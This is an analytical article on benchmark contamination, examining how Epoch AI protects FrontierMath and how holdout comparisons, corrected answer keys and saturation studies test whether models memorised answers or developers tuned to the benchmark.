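Testers can protect their questions better when a model is *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, because they can run it on their own computers without sending anything to the developer. This does not help with the strongest models, which are closed. Large open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many testers pay a hosting company to run the model for them. *How far behind are open models* reports that Epoch AI and METR are careful to use such companies for Chinese models. Testers then have to trust the host instead of the developer, and the hosted copy may not work as well as the original.

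Secure hardware could reduce the need for trust. The model would run in a sealed part of a chip that neither the developer nor the benchmark's owner could inspect, and a cryptographic proof would show which software ran. But the developer would have to make a very large model work on such hardware, and researchers have broken similar protections on ordinary processors. Secure hardware played no known part in the FrontierMath scores.

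Another safeguard is to test a model on problems written after it was trained. DeepSeek-R1, for example, could not have trained on the AIME 2025 problems because they did not exist yet. But later models can train on such problems once they are published, and a new set may be easier or harder than the last.

A tester can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers before the test and reveal the answers afterwards. This proves that the tester didn't change the answers after seeing the results. It doesn't hide the questions, so a developer can still collect them and solve them later.

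Epoch AI also has to avoid leaking the problems itself. It says it publishes full records of model runs only for FrontierMath's public problems, and blocks bots from the site that hosts those records to keep them out of training data.

### How Epoch AI handles each developer

Epoch AI does not seem to have published a secrecy policy for each developer. Its notes on particular tests show that its practice varies.

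| Developer | How Epoch AI has run its models on FrontierMath | Protection mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | API and ChatGPT website | Verbal agreement not to train; holdout sets |
| Google | API, web app and one blind run | Developers did not see the problems in the blind run |
| xAI | API and web app | None |
| Anthropic | Standard scaffold | None |
| DeepSeek | Outside host, for DeepSeek-V3.2 | Chosen for data security |

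The table may omit protections that Epoch AI agreed to privately, such as zero data retention. The notes on Grok 4 do not mention what xAI could do with the problems.

The precaution with DeepSeek made its model's score less precise. So many requests failed on Fireworks, the hosting company that ran the model, that Epoch AI tested it on only a random 100 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3. On public benchmarks, the model had done equally well on Fireworks and on DeepSeek's own service, so using a host probably did not lower its score much.

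### Results on the held-out problems

If OpenAI's models had memorised answers, they should do better on the problems whose answers OpenAI has than on the others. Epoch AI has published this comparison for three models. The table shows how many problems each model solved in each group. The GPT-5 Pro row counts problems solved in at least one of two runs, and the counts for GPT-5.4 Pro come from rounded percentages.

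| Model | Set | OpenAI has the answers | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the held-out problems, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. For GPT-5 Pro, Epoch AI found that five of the eight solved problems were held out. If those eight had been a random selection from the 48, the expected number would have been 8 × 20/48, or 3.3. The probability of exactly k is

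C(20, k) · C(28, 8 − k) / C(48, 8),

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding the probabilities for k = 5 to 8 gives about 0.18, so a result like this could easily be chance.

Even a sample this small can rule out a large effect, if the two groups of problems are equally hard. If having the answers had doubled GPT-5 Pro's odds of solving a problem, there would have been only about a 3% chance that five or more of the eight were held out. A modest advantage remains possible, because that chance would have been about 10% if having the answers had raised the odds by only 30%.

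The two groups of problems may not be equally hard, however. GPT-5.2 Pro solved ten held-out problems when chance would predict about six, and the probability of ten or more is only 2%. For GPT-5.4 Pro, the probability of 11 or more is between 3% and 4%. Epoch AI calls that model's difference not statistically significant, which is consistent with a test that counts large gaps in either direction. The two models' results are not independent, because they solve many of the same problems. But having the answers to the other 28 problems is unlikely to have made OpenAI's models worse at them, so the held-out problems may be easier. If so, the comparison could hide some benefit from memorisation. Epoch AI was right to say that GPT-5.2 Pro's result was no evidence of over-fitting, but the result is only weak evidence against it.

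Comparing OpenAI's models with other companies' models would help separate the effect of access from differences in difficulty. If Claude and Gemini models also solve a larger share of the held-out Tier 4 problems, those problems are probably easier. Any remaining difference between their results and those of OpenAI's models would give a better estimate of how much access affected OpenAI's scores. Epoch AI has the scores needed for this comparison but does not seem to have published it.

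On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored about ten points higher on the problems whose answers OpenAI has than on the 53 held-out problems. Memorisation would produce a gap in this direction, but with so few held-out problems the margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the true difference could be zero or as large as 25 points. Epoch AI chose the held-out solutions at random, but apparently only from the later batch. If the problems in that batch were harder or contained more errors, that could also explain the gap.

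Even if the whole gap came from leaked answers, most of the rise in scores would remain. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 42% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have, while the top score was 2% when the benchmark launched.

Humanity's Last Exam also kept a private set of questions for the same purpose, but its organisers do not seem to have published a comparison of models' scores on the private and public questions.

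### Evidence from unsolved and faulty problems

If GPT-5 had memorised every answer that OpenAI had, it should have solved at least 237 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3. Across Epoch AI's 32 runs, it solved only 134 different problems, so it never solved at least 103 of those whose answers OpenAI had. This rules out wholesale memorisation, but GPT-5 may still have learned some of the answers.

The many errors in both tests provide another way to check whether models memorised the answers. When the stored answer is wrong, a model gets credit for memorising it but not for solving the problem. Correcting the answers should lower the score of a model that relied on memory and raise the score of one that did not.

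GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from about 35% to about 73% when Epoch AI corrected errors in the problems in June 2026. OpenAI had released the model before then, so it could not have trained it on the new answers. If GPT-5.5 had memorised the old answers to all 28 problems that OpenAI had, it would have scored 58% on the original version even while failing every held-out problem. Its results look much more like those of a model that solved problems but lost credit because of the errors in them.

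The same reasoning applies to HLE, whose questions have been public since early 2025. In the audit by Zhai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro matched the original answer on only 19% of the questions whose statement or answer needed changing. It scored about 48% on the other text questions, calculated from its overall score. Memorising the answer key would have helped about equally on both groups. The other four models had a similar gap, and none matched the original answer on more than 20% of the changed questions.

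Memorised answers could therefore account for at most about a fifth of the questions for these models. The true share is probably much lower, because a model can also match a faulty answer by making the same mistake as its author. The test would miss cases in which a model remembered an answer but submitted a different one it had worked out. It also covers only models from late 2025 and early 2026.

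Results from companies that never had OpenAI's access to FrontierMath are better evidence about the rise as a whole. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score on Tier 4, and Google DeepMind's multi-agent system later set a record of 48%. After the corrections, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch AI ran both models on its standard scaffold. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on the tier in early 2026, so Anthropic's models improved very quickly without OpenAI's copy of the answers.

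### Training on problems and choosing methods by their scores

A developer can benefit from a test without training on any of its questions. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model with slightly different methods, tests them all on FrontierMath and keeps the best. The company has kept a promise not to train on the problems, but the scores have influenced which model it releases and which methods it uses next.

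This can raise a score in two ways, the first of which is luck. If all 20 versions would score 25% on average, and their results on 237 problems vary independently, the best would score about 30% by chance. It would fall back to about 25% on new problems, so a holdout set can catch this inflation.

The second is real improvement at the kind of problem the test contains. For example, the company might find that one training method produces better short answers in number theory, and use it more. The model would also do better on the held-out problems, because they resemble the others. A holdout set can't show whether the model improved only at this kind of problem or at mathematics in general. The higher score would reflect a real ability, but might exaggerate how much the model had improved at research.

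OpenAI's access to FrontierMath may have helped more with checking models than with training them. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* suggests using such problems to check a *process verifier*, a model that judges each step of another model's reasoning. A developer could train the verifier on other data, then use FrontierMath to test whether its judgments are accurate on very hard problems. The verifier could then guide reinforcement learning or help a model choose between lines of reasoning during a test.

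Other companies get less feedback from FrontierMath. Epoch AI usually tests their models around release, so they get a score but cannot test hundreds of experimental versions. OpenAI can run its copy whenever it likes. However, a company with OpenAI's resources could hire mathematicians to write a similar private test, or set aside some of its own training problems. Access to FrontierMath probably saved OpenAI time and money, but did not give it anything its rivals could not build.

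McAleese denied that OpenAI trained o3 on FrontierMath or used the benchmark in this way. OpenAI had reportedly chosen the version of o3 to announce before looking at its FrontierMath results. The verbal agreement that Besiroglu described covers only training. For GPT-5 and later models, it is unclear whether OpenAI used FrontierMath scores to choose between methods.

### Whether private tests last longer

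Keeping questions private seems to affect some comparisons between models. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Developers of open models may have tuned them more closely to public tests. Poor hosting could also explain some of the difference, because testers often run open models through hosting companies to protect private questions.

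Privacy does not necessarily make a test useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examined 60 text-based benchmarks. To measure saturation, they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. S is close to 1 when the difference is small compared with SE, and close to 0 when it is large. To calculate SE, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few very large tests don't dominate the results. They therefore treat a test with 300 questions as if it had about 17.

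Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, which the study counts as high saturation. Private and public benchmarks had similar values, with no statistically significant difference, but only four of the 60 were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true rate among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The study is therefore weak evidence that private and public benchmarks are equally likely to be saturated. It also measures saturation at only one point in time, so it doesn't show how quickly each benchmark became saturated.

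The number of questions was more clearly related to saturation, and larger tests tended to separate the best models better. Age also mattered when Akhtar and colleagues considered several factors together, but the trend for age alone was modest. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old.

S can also be high both when models have mastered a test and when the test is too hard for all of them. If the best model on FrontierMath had scored 2% at launch and the fifth-best 1%, S would have been about 0.94, in the study's highest category. Akhtar and colleagues use the term *stagnation* for a high S with scores far below the maximum, and note that new kinds of models can make such a test useful again. Reasoning models did this for FrontierMath.

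A private test can saturate without a leak, because secrecy prevents memorisation but does not stop models from improving. FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated in 14 months, from July 2025 to September 2026, even though nearly all its problems were private. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions are mostly public, were still below 75% in November 2026, 22 months after its release.
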